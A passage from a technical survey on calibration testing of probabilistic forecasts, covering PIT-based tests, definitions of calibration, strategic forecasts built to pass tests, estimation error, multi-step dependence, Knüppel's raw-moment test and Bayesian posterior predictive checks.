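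*Combining Forecasts* (Wallis, 2011) reports rejection rates from a simulation in which the true process is an autoregression on the last two values, with noise variance 1. One forecaster uses only y_(t-1), and another receives the data a period late and uses only y_(t-2). Each issues the correct distribution given that single value, so both have uniform PIT values. The table shows how often Berkowitz's test rejected each forecaster at the 5% level in 500 simulated samples of 150 observations.

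| Coefficients of y_(t-1) and y_(t-2) | Forecast variance using y_(t-1) | Rejected | Forecast variance using y_(t-2) | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and −0.6 | 1.56 | 100% | 4.52 | 100% |
| 0.15 and 0.2 | 1.04 | 17% | 1.02 | 30% |
| 0 and 0.95 | 10.26 | 99% | 1 | 6% |
| −0.5 and 0.3 | 1.10 | 62% | 1.27 | 97% |

In the third row, y_(t-2) is the only past value that matters, so the second forecaster is correct and the test rejects at about its nominal rate. In the other rows, the test usually detects the omission when the omission makes the forecasts much less precise. In the second row, where the test often misses the omission, including the missing value would reduce the variance by only 2% to 4%.

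The reply fails for the unfocused forecaster. The proof above holds for any history of μ_t, so these PIT values remain independent however strongly the series depends on its past. The same is true of Hamill's forecaster if the student is chosen at random. Mitchell and Wallis could reasonably object that real forecasters do not make a new random error every day. If τ_t were persistent, a little dependence would appear. For example, if τ_t had an autocorrelation of 0.9, the forecast errors would have an autocorrelation of only 0.18, about two standard errors from zero with 150 observations.

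Tsyplakov's comment on the exchange makes a broader objection. Mitchell and Wallis recognized that "complete calibration" is not enough for forecasts that use outside information, but they kept the definition. Even for forecasts based only on the series' own past, ordinary tests can miss very strong dependence. In Tsyplakov's example, each observation follows N(m_t, λ), where m_t depends on the previous observation through

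m_t = √(1 − λ) Φ⁻¹({K |2Φ(y_(t-1)) − 1|}).

Here the braces denote the fractional part and K is a large integer. The long-run distribution is N(0, 1) and the series has no autocorrelation. A forecaster who always issues N(0, 1) therefore has uniform PIT values. For large K, ordinary tests do not detect the dependence between these values, because a tiny change in one value moves the next anywhere in its range. With λ = 0.01, the forecast standard deviation is ten times too large.

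Comparing log scores would show almost immediately that N(m_t, λ) is better, by an average of 2.3 per observation, but only if someone had already proposed it as an alternative. Tsyplakov concedes that the example is artificial. He thinks tests can guide improvements to a model, but he recommends average proper scores for choosing among forecasts. He also agrees with Mitchell and Wallis that a separate sharpness criterion seems excessive, since proper scores already include sharpness.

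### Correct with respect to what?

The disagreement arose partly because "calibrated" had several meanings. Four definitions cover most of them:

- Probabilistic calibration: the PIT values are uniform over all forecasts together.
- Marginal calibration: the average of the forecast distributions equals the long-run distribution of the outcomes.
- Auto-calibration, defined above: F(y) = P(Y ≤ y | F).
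- Calibration given an information set Ω: F(y) = P(Y ≤ y | Ω), so the forecast is the best that anyone could make from Ω.

A forecast calibrated given Ω is also auto-calibrated, because it is a function of Ω and averaging P(Y ≤ y | Ω) over all the situations that lead to the same F still gives F(y). Auto-calibration implies both probabilistic and marginal calibration. The PIT value is uniform given F, so it is uniform overall, and averaging F(y) = P(Y ≤ y | F) over the forecasts gives P(Y ≤ y), as marginal calibration requires. None of these implications holds in reverse. The table applies the definitions to forecasts in Gneiting and colleagues' set-up.

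| Forecast | Probabilistic | Marginal | Auto | Given μ_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(μ_t, 1) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| N(0, 2) | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Unfocused | yes | no | no | no |
| N(2μ_t, 2) | yes | no | no | no |
| N(−μ_t, 1) | no | yes | no | no |

Gneiting and colleagues check marginal calibration by plotting the difference between the average forecast distribution function and the observed one. This plot shows that the unfocused forecaster is not marginally calibrated, since its average forecast has variance 2.5 while the outcomes have variance 2. They also define exceedance calibration, which compares thresholds instead of probabilities, but they know of no obvious way to check it from data.

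A forecaster can pass both the PIT check and the marginal check and still be wrong every time. Suppose outcomes lie between 0 and 4, and each forecast spreads its probability evenly over two unit intervals. Four forecasts occur equally often, in random order:

| Intervals in the forecast | Forecast probability of the lower interval | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 and 1–2 | 50% | 75% |
| 1–2 and 3–4 | 50% | 75% |
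| 0–1 and 2–3 | 50% | 25% |
| 2–3 and 3–4 | 50% | 25% |

Suppose the outcomes are evenly spread within each interval. Half of all PIT values then fall below 0.5 and half above, evenly spread on each side. Each unit interval receives 25% of the outcomes and 25% of the average forecast probability. A reliability diagram can reveal the error by comparing each stated probability of an event, such as an outcome below 1.5, with how often the event occurred when that probability was stated. When these forecasts give that event a probability of 75%, it happens 87.5% of the time. Gneiting and Resin use the term "threshold calibration" for agreement at every threshold. Auto-calibration implies threshold calibration, which in turn implies marginal calibration.

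Wilkinson and Ferro (2026), in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, point out that a forecast is auto-calibrated exactly when it is ideal for some information set. This explains why N(0, 2) is auto-calibrated and the unfocused forecast is not. If the unfocused forecast is centred at 2, either μ_t is 1.5 and the copy is above it, or μ_t is 2.5 and the copy is below it. Because μ_t follows N(0, 1), it is 1.5 in 88% of these cases, so the outcomes average 1.6 instead of 2.

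Even when each forecast is auto-calibrated, the PIT values can be autocorrelated, as they are for the forecast N(0, 4/3) in the running example. Wilkinson and Ferro therefore use a stronger condition, which requires each F_t to be correct given itself and all earlier forecasts and outcomes. They prove that a sequence of forecasts meets this condition if and only if each PIT value is uniform and independent of the current forecast and all earlier forecasts and outcomes. Standard PIT tests do not check independence from the current forecast, which is the part of the condition that the unfocused forecaster fails.

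Strähl and Ziegel extended the idea to competing forecasters with cross-calibration, which requires a forecast to remain correct when we also condition on the competitors' forecasts. N(0, 2) fails this requirement if a competitor issues N(μ_t, 1).

Tsyplakov gives a general recipe for tests. Choose any quantity m computed from the outcome, and let m̄ be the value that the forecast leads one to expect. If the forecast is calibrated given Ω, then

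E[(m − m̄) h] = 0

for every h computed from Ω. With m = 1{u_t ≤ p} and h = 1, this is the ordinary check of uniformity. Other choices of h test whether the errors depend on something the forecaster knew. For the unfocused forecaster, let m be the outcome and h the forecast's centre. The expectation is then −0.25, and the correlation between the error and the centre is −0.2. A test of that correlation needs about 200 forecasts for an 80% chance of detecting it.

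### Forecasts designed to pass

A forecaster can pass the checks knowing nothing about the series except a range that its values stay within. Taylor (2020), in *A Strategic Predictive Distribution for Tests of Probabilistic Calibration*, gives a method. Before each period, the forecaster independently draws u_t from the uniform distribution on [0, 1], then puts probability u_t on a value B that is too low to occur and probability 1 − u_t on a value A that is too high to occur. The outcome always falls between B and A, where the forecast distribution function equals u_t. The PIT value is therefore u_t, so the sequence of PIT values is independent and uniform whatever the series does within that range.

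Engle and Manganelli had earlier devised a similar example for value at risk. A forecaster who issues an absurdly high 5% quantile on a random 5% of days, and an absurdly low one on all other days, gets the right number of independent hits and so passes Christoffersen's test.

If the series has no natural limits, A and B can be 100 standard deviations from the mean, so outcomes will almost certainly not fall beyond them in a sample of ordinary length. Taylor accepts that anyone who glanced at such forecasts would see they were wrong, and that they would probably score badly. But nobody looks at every forecast in a competition with thousands of series, and some studies report only calibration tests. A forecaster might also use the method only part of the time and still get a competitive score.

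Taylor's remedy is to add the forecast's median, m̂_t, to the regression in Berkowitz's test:

z_t = c + ρ z_(t-1) + γ m̂_t + ε_t.

For a calibrated forecast, c, ρ and γ are zero. In the strategic forecast, the median is B when u_t exceeds 0.5 and A when u_t is below 0.5, so high normal scores coincide with low medians. With constant A and B, the correlation between the scores and the medians is −0.8. Using the mean instead of the median would work less well, because a forecaster with a good estimate of the mean can choose A and B each period so that the forecast's mean matches that estimate. Taylor does not claim that the new test is impossible to evade.

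The added term also helps detect honest mistakes. It responds to the unfocused forecaster, and more strongly to the overreacting forecast N(2μ_t, 2), where the correlation between the normal score and the median is −0.71. It can't respond to N(0, 2) because that forecast's median never changes. N(0, 2) is auto-calibrated, so finding what it leaves out requires information from outside the forecast.

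### Grouping forecasts by their stated uncertainty

The median reveals errors in the centre that depend on the forecast, but a forecaster may also misjudge which outcomes are more uncertain. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* recommends sorting the forecasts by predicted standard deviation, dividing them into three to ten groups of equal size, and running the usual check in each group. The main target is models that understate uncertainty when the predicted standard deviation is low and overstate it when the predicted standard deviation is high. These errors can cancel in a pooled check, so a model can pass even though it is least reliable when its predicted uncertainty is lowest.

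Grouping also shows the opposite fault in the forecaster who was sharper than the ideal one. The outcomes have variance 1 when the stated variance is 0.625, and variance 0.0625 when the stated variance is 0.156.

Splitting the forecasts into groups leaves a smaller sample in each, so a gap must be larger to be detected. With 300 forecasts, a pooled Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 5% level rejects when the largest gap exceeds 0.078. With three groups of 100, and a correction for running three tests, the gap in some group has to exceed 0.155. The groups share no forecasts, so if the forecasts are independent, the tests are too, and the standard Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, loses almost no power.

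Grouping forecasts by their stated variance can also lead an analyst to the wrong remedy. For Hamill's forecaster, it separates the student whose forecasts are too wide from the other two, who have opposite biases. Together, those biases produce a U-shaped histogram, so the analyst might conclude that the two students understate the uncertainty, although their variance is right. The unfocused forecaster always states a variance of 1.25, so grouping by variance does not separate its forecasts.

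### Successive forecasts of one event

Many forecasters revise their forecast of a single outcome, such as economic growth in a given year, as news arrives. The PIT values F_1(y), …, F_n(y) of the successive forecasts F_1, …, F_n then all depend on the same outcome y, so they are not independent even if every forecast is ideal. Wilkinson and Ferro developed what they describe as the first calibration test for such sequences of probability forecasts.

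They call the sequence auto-calibrated if each forecast is correct given itself and all the earlier ones. Today's forecast must then equal the average of the forecasts that might be issued tomorrow, since any revision that one could predict should already be part of it. A random draw from tomorrow's forecast therefore looks, from today's standpoint, like a draw from today's. The test uses such draws in place of outcomes:

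1. Draw a synthetic outcome from F_2 and compute its PIT value under F_1.
2. Do the same for each later pair, drawing from F_(i+1) and evaluating under F_i.
3. Compute the PIT value of the actual outcome under the last forecast, F_n.
4. Test whether these n values are independent and uniform, with any of the usual tests.

Suppose the outcome is the sum of daily changes, each N(0, 1), and the forecaster sees one change a day. If the forecaster moves the centre of the forecast only halfway from its previous value to the correct one each day, the forecast reflects part of each change late. Successive revisions then tend to go in the same direction, and the synthetic PIT values depend on the earlier forecasts. The economist William Nordhaus had already proposed testing sequences of point forecasts for predictable revisions of this kind.

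If the forecaster instead centres every forecast correctly but believes that the daily changes have variance 4, revisions of the centre are unpredictable, so Nordhaus's approach does not detect the error. The synthetic PIT values are too concentrated around 0.5, but only slightly when many days remain. With k days left, their normal scores have variance (4k − 3)/(4k), which is 0.93 for ten days and 0.25 for one, so most of the evidence comes from the last few forecasts.

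The test mainly checks whether the forecasts are consistent with one another, because only the last of the n values involves the outcome. A well-constructed sequence of forecasts for one country's growth would probably pass even if the analyst mistakenly compared it with another country's figure. Wilkinson and Ferro also construct three successive forecasts that are not auto-calibrated, even though the synthetic PIT values for neighbouring pairs are independent and uniform. Comparing the first forecast with the third reveals the error.

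## Judging forecasts as issued and forecasts several steps ahead

A forecast from an estimated model can be wrong because the model is wrong or because its parameter estimates are inaccurate. Econometricians disagree about whether a test should reject forecasts whose only flaw is estimation error. Forecasts made several periods ahead raise a separate problem, because their PIT values are dependent even when every forecast is right.

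### Fixed, rolling and recursive estimation

An out-of-sample evaluation uses R observations for the first estimate and then forecasts P later ones. In the fixed scheme, the analyst estimates the parameters once and uses them for every forecast. In the rolling scheme, the analyst re-estimates them before each forecast from the latest R observations, and in the recursive scheme, from all the observations so far. Dropping old observations lets rolling estimates adapt faster if the process changes, but makes them less precise than recursive ones if it doesn't.

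The scheme determines how estimation error affects a test. Suppose the data are independent draws from N(μ, 1), and each forecast is a normal distribution with variance 1 and the estimated mean. A simple test checks whether half of the PIT values fall below 0.5. The table shows how often this test, at a nominal 5% level, rejects the correct model in large samples.

| P/R | Fixed | Rolling | Recursive |
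|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.7% | 5.0% | 5% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 2.7% | 5% |
| 5 | 34% | 0.3% | 5% |

In the fixed scheme, an estimate that is too high makes every forecast too high, so the errors accumulate. In the rolling scheme, a run of high outcomes soon raises the forecasts, which lowers the PIT values that follow, so the errors offset each other. In the recursive scheme, these two effects cancel for any smooth model that is estimated by maximum likelihood and omits no relevant history. Rossi and Sekhposyan (2013), in *Conditional Predictive Density Evaluation in the Presence of Instabilities*, give a general formula for the recursive case, in which both effects are proportional to 1 − (R/P) log(1 + P/R).

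When the estimation sample is ten times as large as the evaluation sample, the analyst can ignore estimation error, because it hardly changes the size of the test even under the fixed scheme.

### Two hypotheses about an estimated forecast

Corradi and Swanson ask whether the model's distribution is correct at the pseudo-true parameter value, the one the estimator would reach with unlimited data. Estimation error is then a nuisance, which their bootstrap takes into account. Rossi and Sekhposyan (2016), in *Alternative Tests for Correct Specification of Conditional Predictive Densities*, a paper published in 2019, ask instead whether the forecasts were right as issued:

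F_t(y; θ̂_t) = G_t(y) for every y and every t,

where θ̂_t is the estimate from the latest R observations. This hypothesis concerns the model, the estimation method and the window length together, so a model could pass with a window of 80 quarters and fail with one of 40.

They argue that the pseudo-true value may be a poor guide to how well a model forecasts when it is estimated on a short sample. Many published forecasts also combine several models with judgement, and outsiders cannot correct these forecasts for estimation error because they don't know the models.

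The results in the table above have opposite interpretations under the two hypotheses. In the fixed scheme with P/R = 5, Corradi and Swanson would count the 34% as false rejections because the model is right, while Rossi and Sekhposyan would count them as correct because the forecasts were centred in the wrong place. Rossi and Sekhposyan therefore consider it meaningless to compare the power of the two tests.

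Their main statistic is the scaled Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, with H(r) again the share of PIT values that are at most r:

κ = √P × the largest value of |H(r) − r|.

Under their hypothesis, F_t equals G_t with the estimates already included, so Rosenblatt's theorem applies. The PIT values of one-step forecasts are independent and uniform, and κ has the same large-sample distribution for every model. Rossi and Sekhposyan obtained a 5% critical value of 1.339 by simulation, slightly below the textbook 1.36, partly because they search only a grid of 1,001 values of r and can miss the exact peak. Berkowitz's test also keeps its usual critical values. The hypothesis therefore formally justifies Diebold and colleagues' practice of ignoring estimation error.

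To run the test graphically, an analyst plots H(r) against r, adds the 45-degree line, and draws bands at r ± 1.339/√P. The test rejects if the curve leaves the bands anywhere. With 80 forecasts, the bands lie 0.15 above and below the line. An analyst who cares only about the lowest quarter of the distribution can replace 1.339 with 0.996 and look only at r up to 0.25.

### Whether the hypothesis can hold for real data

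Zhu and Timmermann (2020), in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, objected to a related hypothesis, tested by Giacomini and White, that two estimated models have the same expected loss given the past. With squared errors, this hypothesis requires the true conditional mean to lie halfway between the two forecasts. If one forecast is the average of the last R observations and the other is always zero, the true conditional mean must be half that average. Zhu and Timmermann consider it unnatural for a process to depend on how an analyst estimates a model.

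The objection applies at least as strongly to Rossi and Sekhposyan's hypothesis, which requires the whole true distribution to match the estimated one. Their example of a dynamically misspecified model that satisfies the hypothesis starts from

y_(t+1) = c_(t+1) + ρ y_t + e_(t+1),

with standard normal noise. The analyst leaves out y_t and forecasts N(m_t, 1), where m_t is the average of the last R observations. To make this forecast correct, Rossi and Sekhposyan set c_(t+1) = m_t − ρ y_t. Substituting this into the equation gives

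y_(t+1) = m_t + e_(t+1).

The term ρ y_t has cancelled, so the model omits nothing that would help the forecast. This must happen in any such example because, under the hypothesis, the forecast equals the true distribution given all relevant history. The model is misspecified only relative to the first equation as written.

The resulting series has coefficients on the last R observations that add up to 1, so each shock permanently changes the level of the series by 2/(R + 1) of the shock's size. Rossi and Sekhposyan's assumptions exclude series in which shocks have permanent effects, although they describe this series as meeting those assumptions. The one-step result still holds, because u_(t+1) = Φ(e_(t+1)) however the series behaves.

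For a series with fixed parameters, the hypothesis is almost always false, because the estimate almost always differs from the true value. But the test seldom detects this in the rolling scheme. If the data are independent draws from N(μ, 1) and R = 40, estimation error makes the distribution of the PIT values differ from uniform by at most 0.003. A gap of that size reaches the critical value only with about 200,000 forecasts. As the first table suggests, the test will usually reject such forecasts much less than 5% of the time when P is several times R. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that estimation error is harmless.

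The weaker hypothesis that the PIT values are independent and uniform can hold for ordinary data. The Bayesian forecast N(m, 1 + 1/n) from the first section satisfies this hypothesis, although the forecast never equals the true distribution N(μ, 1). *Simple Tests for the Correct Specification of Conditional Predictive Densities* (Ganics and Puig Codina, 2025) also starts from the PIT values. It covers rolling and expanding windows and allows non-stationary series. *A Bootstrap Approach for Generalized Autocontour Testing* (2016) instead changes the forecasts, using a bootstrap to build parameter uncertainty into each distribution before computing its PIT value.

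### Simulated size and power

Rossi and Sekhposyan simulated each of four designs 5,000 times. The first is a regression on one random predictor, and the second imitates forecasts of US output growth from the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. The third has changing volatility, and the fourth uses two-step forecasts. The table shows how often κ rejected at the 5% level. Each cell gives the rates for R = 25 and R = 200.

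| Forecasts evaluated (P) | Regression | Output growth | Changing volatility | Two-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.3%, 5.3% | 6.2%, 4.7% | 4.8%, 4.7% | 7.7%, 12.3% |
| 200 | 5.3%, 5.4% | 5.5%, 4.3% | 5.0%, 5.1% | 6.1%, 7.2% |
| 1,000 | 5.0%, 5.3% | 4.9%, 2.1% | 4.9%, 5.3% | 7.4%, 7.2% |

In the simulations, the test's size is mostly accurate for one-step forecasts, but the designs make this easy to achieve. The simulated process takes its parameters from the analyst's rolling estimates, which makes the null hypothesis true. The results therefore confirm the critical values but do not show how the test behaves when the true parameters are fixed.

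The power simulations used windows of 40 observations and 960 forecasts that assumed normal noise. When the noise had a t distribution, κ rejected 15% of the time with 7 degrees of freedom, 49% with 5 and 86% with 4. When the noise was an equally weighted sum of a normal and a skewed chi-squared variable, κ rejected 85% of the time. The Cramér–von Mises version gave similar results. These errors in the shape of the distribution also violate Corradi and Swanson's hypothesis. None of the power simulations isolates estimation error, the one source of failure on which the two hypotheses differ.

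### A survey and a macroeconomic model

Rossi and Sekhposyan applied the test to the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which economists give probabilities for ranges of output growth and inflation in the current and the next calendar year. For the surveys from late 1981 to 2011, they averaged the probabilities across forecasters and fitted a normal distribution to each average. They also tested one-quarter-ahead forecasts from the Smets–Wouters model, a standard model of the US economy with sticky prices and wages. They re-estimated it in rolling windows of 80 quarters and evaluated 80 forecasts, from 1985 to 2004.

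| Forecast | κ | Above 1.339? |
|---|---|---|
| Survey: output growth, current year | 1.53 | yes |
| Survey: output growth, next year | 0.82 | no |
| Survey: inflation, current year | 3.98 | yes |
| Survey: inflation, next year | 3.73 | yes |
| Model: consumption | 2.22 | yes |
| Model: federal funds rate | 1.87 | yes |
| Model: output growth | 1.44 | yes |
| Model: inflation | 1.24 | no |
| Model: wages | 1.15 | no |
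| Model: hours worked | 0.97 | no |
| Model: investment | 0.69 | no |

The plots show that the survey's distributions for current-year inflation were too wide, with few outcomes in either tail. Next-year inflation was on average 0.69 percentage points lower than forecast. After Rossi and Sekhposyan shifted the distributions by this amount, the test no longer rejected correct specification. Forecasters could not have made this correction at the time, because it uses the average error over the whole sample. Low consumption and output growth occurred less often than the model predicted, and its distributions for the federal funds rate were too wide on both sides. In Diebold and colleagues' histograms, the survey's next-year output forecasts and the model's forecasts of hours and wages also appeared misspecified. Rossi and Sekhposyan attribute these additional rejections to the histograms' intervals,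 which apply to one bar at a time.

The survey results are less certain than they appear in the table. The critical value is valid only if the PIT values are independent, but forecasters revise their distribution for the same calendar year every quarter. The 122 surveys therefore cover only about 31 outcomes for each variable. If the four PIT values for each outcome were identical, the critical value would double to about 2.7. The result for current-year output growth would then no longer be significant, but both inflation results still would be.

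### Misspecification that comes and goes

Forecasts can also be wrong in opposite ways at different times. Suppose 100 outcomes are on average 0.3 standard deviations above the centres of their forecasts, and the next 100 are on average 0.3 below. About 38% of PIT values fall below 0.5 in the first half and about 62% in the second, but the share over all 200 is about 50%.

Rossi and Sekhposyan's 2013 test looks for such changes. Let Ψ(τ, r) be the sum of 1{u_t ≤ r} − r over the first fraction τ of the forecasts, divided by √P. The statistic is the largest value, over τ and r, of

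[Ψ(τ, r) − τ Ψ(1, r)]² + Ψ(1, r)².

The first term compares the early forecasts with the whole sample, so it responds to change, while the second responds to errors that persist on average. In the example, at τ = r = 0.5, the second term is only noise, but the quantity that is squared in the first term is about 3.3 standard errors from zero.

This test requires Corradi and Swanson's hypothesis to hold at every date. The analyst therefore has to estimate a covariance that allows for estimation error and simulate the critical values. In simulations, the combined test had good power against both constant and changing errors. A test for change alone had no power against constant errors. A test of average calibration detected constant errors better than the combined test did but could miss changing ones.

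When applied to the survey, the test rejected correct specification for the forecasts of current-year inflation. The largest value of the statistic indicated a change in the second quarter of 1979, near the start of Paul Volcker's chairmanship of the Federal Reserve. The forecasts were considerably better calibrated before then and greatly overstated the risk of extreme inflation afterwards. A histogram for the whole period would have shown the misspecification but not when it began.

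### Why correct forecasts several steps ahead have dependent PIT values

When a forecaster forecasts h periods ahead, they must issue the next h − 1 forecasts before seeing the first one's outcome. A shock can therefore move several outcomes in the same direction before any forecast can account for it.

Take the autoregression y_t = 0.5 y_(t-1) + e_t from the running example. Substituting for y_(t-1) gives

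y_t = 0.25 y_(t-2) + e_t + 0.5 e_(t-1).

The correct two-step forecast is N(0.25 y_(t-2), 1.25), and its normal score is

z_t = (e_t + 0.5 e_(t-1)) / √1.25.

The next score, z_(t+1), also contains e_t, so the lag-one autocorrelation is 0.5/1.25 = 0.4. Scores two or more periods apart are independent. In general, the normal scores of correct h-step forecasts from a linear model with normal noise follow a moving average of order h − 1. Knüppel (2011), in *Evaluating the calibration of multi-step-ahead density forecasts using raw moments*, notes that one could test for independence at lags of h or more, but that apparently nobody does.

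Tests that assume independence reject these correct forecasts too often. The average of the scores has 1.8 times the variance it would have under independence, so a nominal 5% test that their mean is zero rejects about 14% of the time. With 100 forecasts, the autocorrelation term in Berkowitz's statistic is about 17, above the critical value of 7.81.

Some economists keep Berkowitz's test but leave the autocorrelation unrestricted, testing only the mean and the variance. This does not give the right size either, because the test still assumes an autoregression. Under a first-order autoregression with autocorrelation 0.4, dependence multiplies the variance of the average score by 2.33, but the correct factor is 1.8. The mean component of the test therefore rejects a correct forecast only about 2.6% of the time, however long the sample.

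### Splitting the series

Diebold and colleagues proposed dividing the PIT values into h subseries. For two-step forecasts these are u_1, u_3, u_5, … and u_2, u_4, u_6, …. If the forecasts are correct, the values within each subseries are independent and uniform, so any standard test applies. The analyst tests each subseries at the 5%/h level (the Bonferroni correction), which keeps the overall rate of false rejections at or below 5% even though the subseries depend on one another.

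This method needs no estimate of the dependence, but it loses power quickly as the horizon grows. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on 100 independent values rejects when the gap exceeds 0.136. With two-step forecasts, each subseries has 50 values and the gap in one of them must exceed about 0.21. With four-step forecasts, each subseries has 25 values and the gap in one of them must exceed about 0.32.

### Estimating the long-run covariance

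Rossi and Sekhposyan keep all the values together and adjust the critical value of κ. The covariance between the curve's heights at r_1 and r_2 is now the sum, over all positive and negative lags d, of

P(u_t ≤ r_1, u_(t+d) ≤ r_2) − r_1 r_2.

The analyst estimates this long-run covariance on a grid of r values, simulates many normal curves with that covariance, and takes the 95th percentile of their maximum heights. If the forecasts are correct, only lags up to h − 1 contribute to the covariance, which helps the analyst choose how many to include.

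The test's size is less accurate for two-step forecasts. In the simulation table, the test rejected between 6% and 12% of the time for these forecasts, and still about 7% with 1,000 of them. In *Uniform calibration tests for forecasting systems with small lead time*, Bröcker (2022) found a similar advantage for one-step forecasts in another class of calibration tests, whose limiting distribution is universal in the one-step case. *Density forecast transformations* (2024) uses Rossi and Sekhposyan's test in simulations of forecasts 4, 8 and 12 quarters ahead.

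### Knüppel's test on raw moments

Knüppel wanted a test with fixed critical values that allows for general forms of dependence. It starts by standardising the PIT values,

x_t = √12 (u_t − 0.5),

so that a uniform u_t gives x_t mean 0 and variance 1. The first four raw moments, the expected values of x_t, x_t², x_t³ and x_t⁴, are then 0, 1, 0 and 1.8. Let D be the vector of differences between the sample averages of these powers and their expected values. The statistic is

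n D′ Ω⁻¹ D,

where n is the number of forecasts and Ω is the estimated long-run covariance matrix of the powers. In large samples it has a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each moment, so the 5% critical value with four moments is 9.49.

For the two-step forecasts above, the long-run variances of x_t and x_t² are about 1.77 and 1.00, compared with 1 and 0.8 under independence. The long-run covariance between odd and even powers is zero for correct forecasts, so with only the first two moments the statistic can be written as

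n (average of x_t)² / 1.77 + n (average of x_t² − 1)² / 1.00.

Suppose a forecaster forgets that uncertainty grows with the horizon and issues N(0.25 y_(t-2), 1) instead of N(0.25 y_(t-2), 1.25). The expected value of x_t² rises to 1.125. A test of the second moment alone would need about 500 forecasts for an 80% chance of detecting the error, so it could easily miss it with the dozens of forecasts typical of quarterly macroeconomic studies.

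Economists had also applied tests of skewness and kurtosis that allow for dependence, but these ignore the mean and the variance, which raw moments reflect. If the normal scores are still normally distributed but have the wrong variance, their kurtosis remains 3 and such a test misses the error. A test based on raw moments can detect it because the fourth raw moment changes.

Knüppel's simulations covered samples of 50 to 1,000 forecasts, with independent, moving-average and autoregressive scores. The wrong forecasts had errors in the mean, the spread, the skewness or the tails, and one had the wrong shape but the right first four moments. The test had good size and power when it used the standardised PIT values, x_t. One likely advantage over normal scores is that |x_t| cannot exceed √3, so x_t⁴ is at most 9. A normal score of 4 would contribute 256 to the sum of fourth powers, and such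 large values make the average and its variance hard to estimate in a small sample.

The analyst can choose the moments to suit the sample. Knüppel suggests that with very few forecasts it may be best to test only the first moment, because higher moments can distort the test's size and reduce its power. The test does not correct for estimated parameters, although Knüppel expects existing formulas could be adapted for this. It also cannot detect an error that leaves all the chosen moments unchanged, whereas κ eventually would. For short series of forecasts made several quarters ahead, though, testing a few well-chosen moments against standard critical values is usually more practical than estimating the covariance of the whole curve.

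## Bayesian predictive checks

The forecasts in the previous section mostly treat one set of parameter estimates as true. A Bayesian analyst instead starts with a prior distribution p(θ), which describes what is known about the parameters θ before seeing the data y, and updates it to a posterior distribution p(θ | y). Averaging the model over either distribution gives a predictive distribution that accounts for uncertainty about θ. To check the model, the analyst simulates whole data sets from this predictive distribution and judges whether the real data look like one of them.

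### Simulating replicated data

Write y_rep for a replicated data set, one that the model might have produced. Its prior and posterior predictive distributions are

p(y_rep) = ∫ p(y_rep | θ) p(θ) dθ and p(y_rep | y) = ∫ p(y_rep | θ) p(θ | y) dθ.

Guttman proposed checking data against the posterior predictive distribution in 1967, and George Box popularised checks against the prior one in 1980. Rubin (1984), in *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician*, gave the posterior version a formal Bayesian definition. Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996), in *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies*, made it a general routine:

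1. Draw θ from the posterior distribution.
2. Simulate a data set of the same size from the model with that θ.
3. Compute a chosen statistic T for the simulated data.
4. Repeat many times, and find the share of replications in which T(y_rep) is at least T(y).

That share is the posterior predictive p-value. A value near 0 or 1 means that the model seldom reproduces this feature of the data.

The choice of predictive distribution can determine whether the data appear to fit the model. Gelman and colleagues take 100 observations with mean 5.1 and a largest absolute value of 8.1. The model is N(θ, 1), with a uniform prior on θ from −100,000 to 100,000. In the posterior predictive check, 15% of replications had a largest absolute value above 8.1, so the data look consistent with the model. The same data look highly unusual under the prior predictive distribution, where nearly every replication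 has a far larger maximum. Box's prior predictive check tests the prior along with the model, which is unhelpful when the analyst chose the prior only for convenience. If the prior is improper, meaning that its total probability is infinite, the prior predictive check isn't defined.

The statistic may also depend on the parameters. Gelman and colleagues call such a statistic a discrepancy, D(y; θ). For each posterior draw of θ, the analyst compares D(y_rep; θ) with D(y; θ). This check can be much less sensitive to misfit than a classical test. Suppose an analyst fits a linear model with 200 coefficients to 250 observations, and the smallest achievable sum of squared standardised residuals is 80. The classical reference distribution has mean 50 and standard deviation 10, so 80 is three standard deviations too high. With the discrepancy version and a flat prior, the standard deviation is 30,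 so 80 is only one standard deviation too high.

Gelman and colleagues recommend plotting the replications as well. They modelled deaths among insured people aged 35 to 64, assuming that the death rate rises ever faster with age. Two versions of the check gave p-values of 10% and 6%. The plot was more informative, as it showed that most replicated series lay above the actual deaths at the oldest ages. They suggested that the insurer had screened out high-risk older people.

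### Choosing a statistic for a time series

A useful statistic measures something that matters for the analysis and that the model does not fit automatically. In the running example, the analyst ignores the time order and models the data as independent draws from N(0, 4/3). The sample mean and variance match the model, so checking them does not detect the misspecification. The lag-one autocorrelation is about 0.5 in the data. In replications of 100 observations, it averages about 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the observed value is far outside the range of the replicated values.

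The longest run of observations with the same sign also responds to dependence. It averages about 7 in the replications and about 11 in series from the true process. Only about 4% of replications have a run of 11 or more. The autocorrelation gives stronger evidence here, but the run length would suit an economist who cares about how long recessions last. For a model of returns, natural test statistics are the largest daily fall and the autocorrelation of squared returns.

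The lag-one autocorrelation is a poor test statistic once the model includes an autoregressive coefficient, because the estimate of that coefficient closely tracks it. For example, a one-lag model fitted to the earlier process, which has coefficients of 0.2 on each of the last two values, reproduces the lag-one autocorrelation and so passes a check of this statistic. But the model understates the lag-two autocorrelation, and with 300 observations the gap is nearly three standard deviations.

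### Double use of the data

Posterior predictive checks use the data once to fit the model and again to test it. A normal mean shows the effect exactly. Suppose y_1, …, y_n are independent draws from N(θ, σ²), σ² is known and the prior on θ is flat. The posterior is then N(ȳ, σ²/n), where ȳ is the sample mean. The mean of a replicated sample varies around θ with variance σ²/n, and θ varies around ȳ by the same amount, so

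ȳ_rep | y follows N(ȳ, 2σ²/n).

This distribution is centred on the observed mean, so P(ȳ_rep ≥ ȳ | y) = 0.5 for every data set. A check of the sample mean therefore never rejects the model, whether it is right or wrong.

For other statistics the effect is partial. Robins, van der Vaart and Ventura (2000), in *Asymptotic Distribution of P Values in Composite Null Models*, proved that under a correct model the p-value behaves in large samples like 1 − Φ(Q), where Q is normal with mean 0 and variance

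τ² = (s² − Ω)/(s² + Ω).

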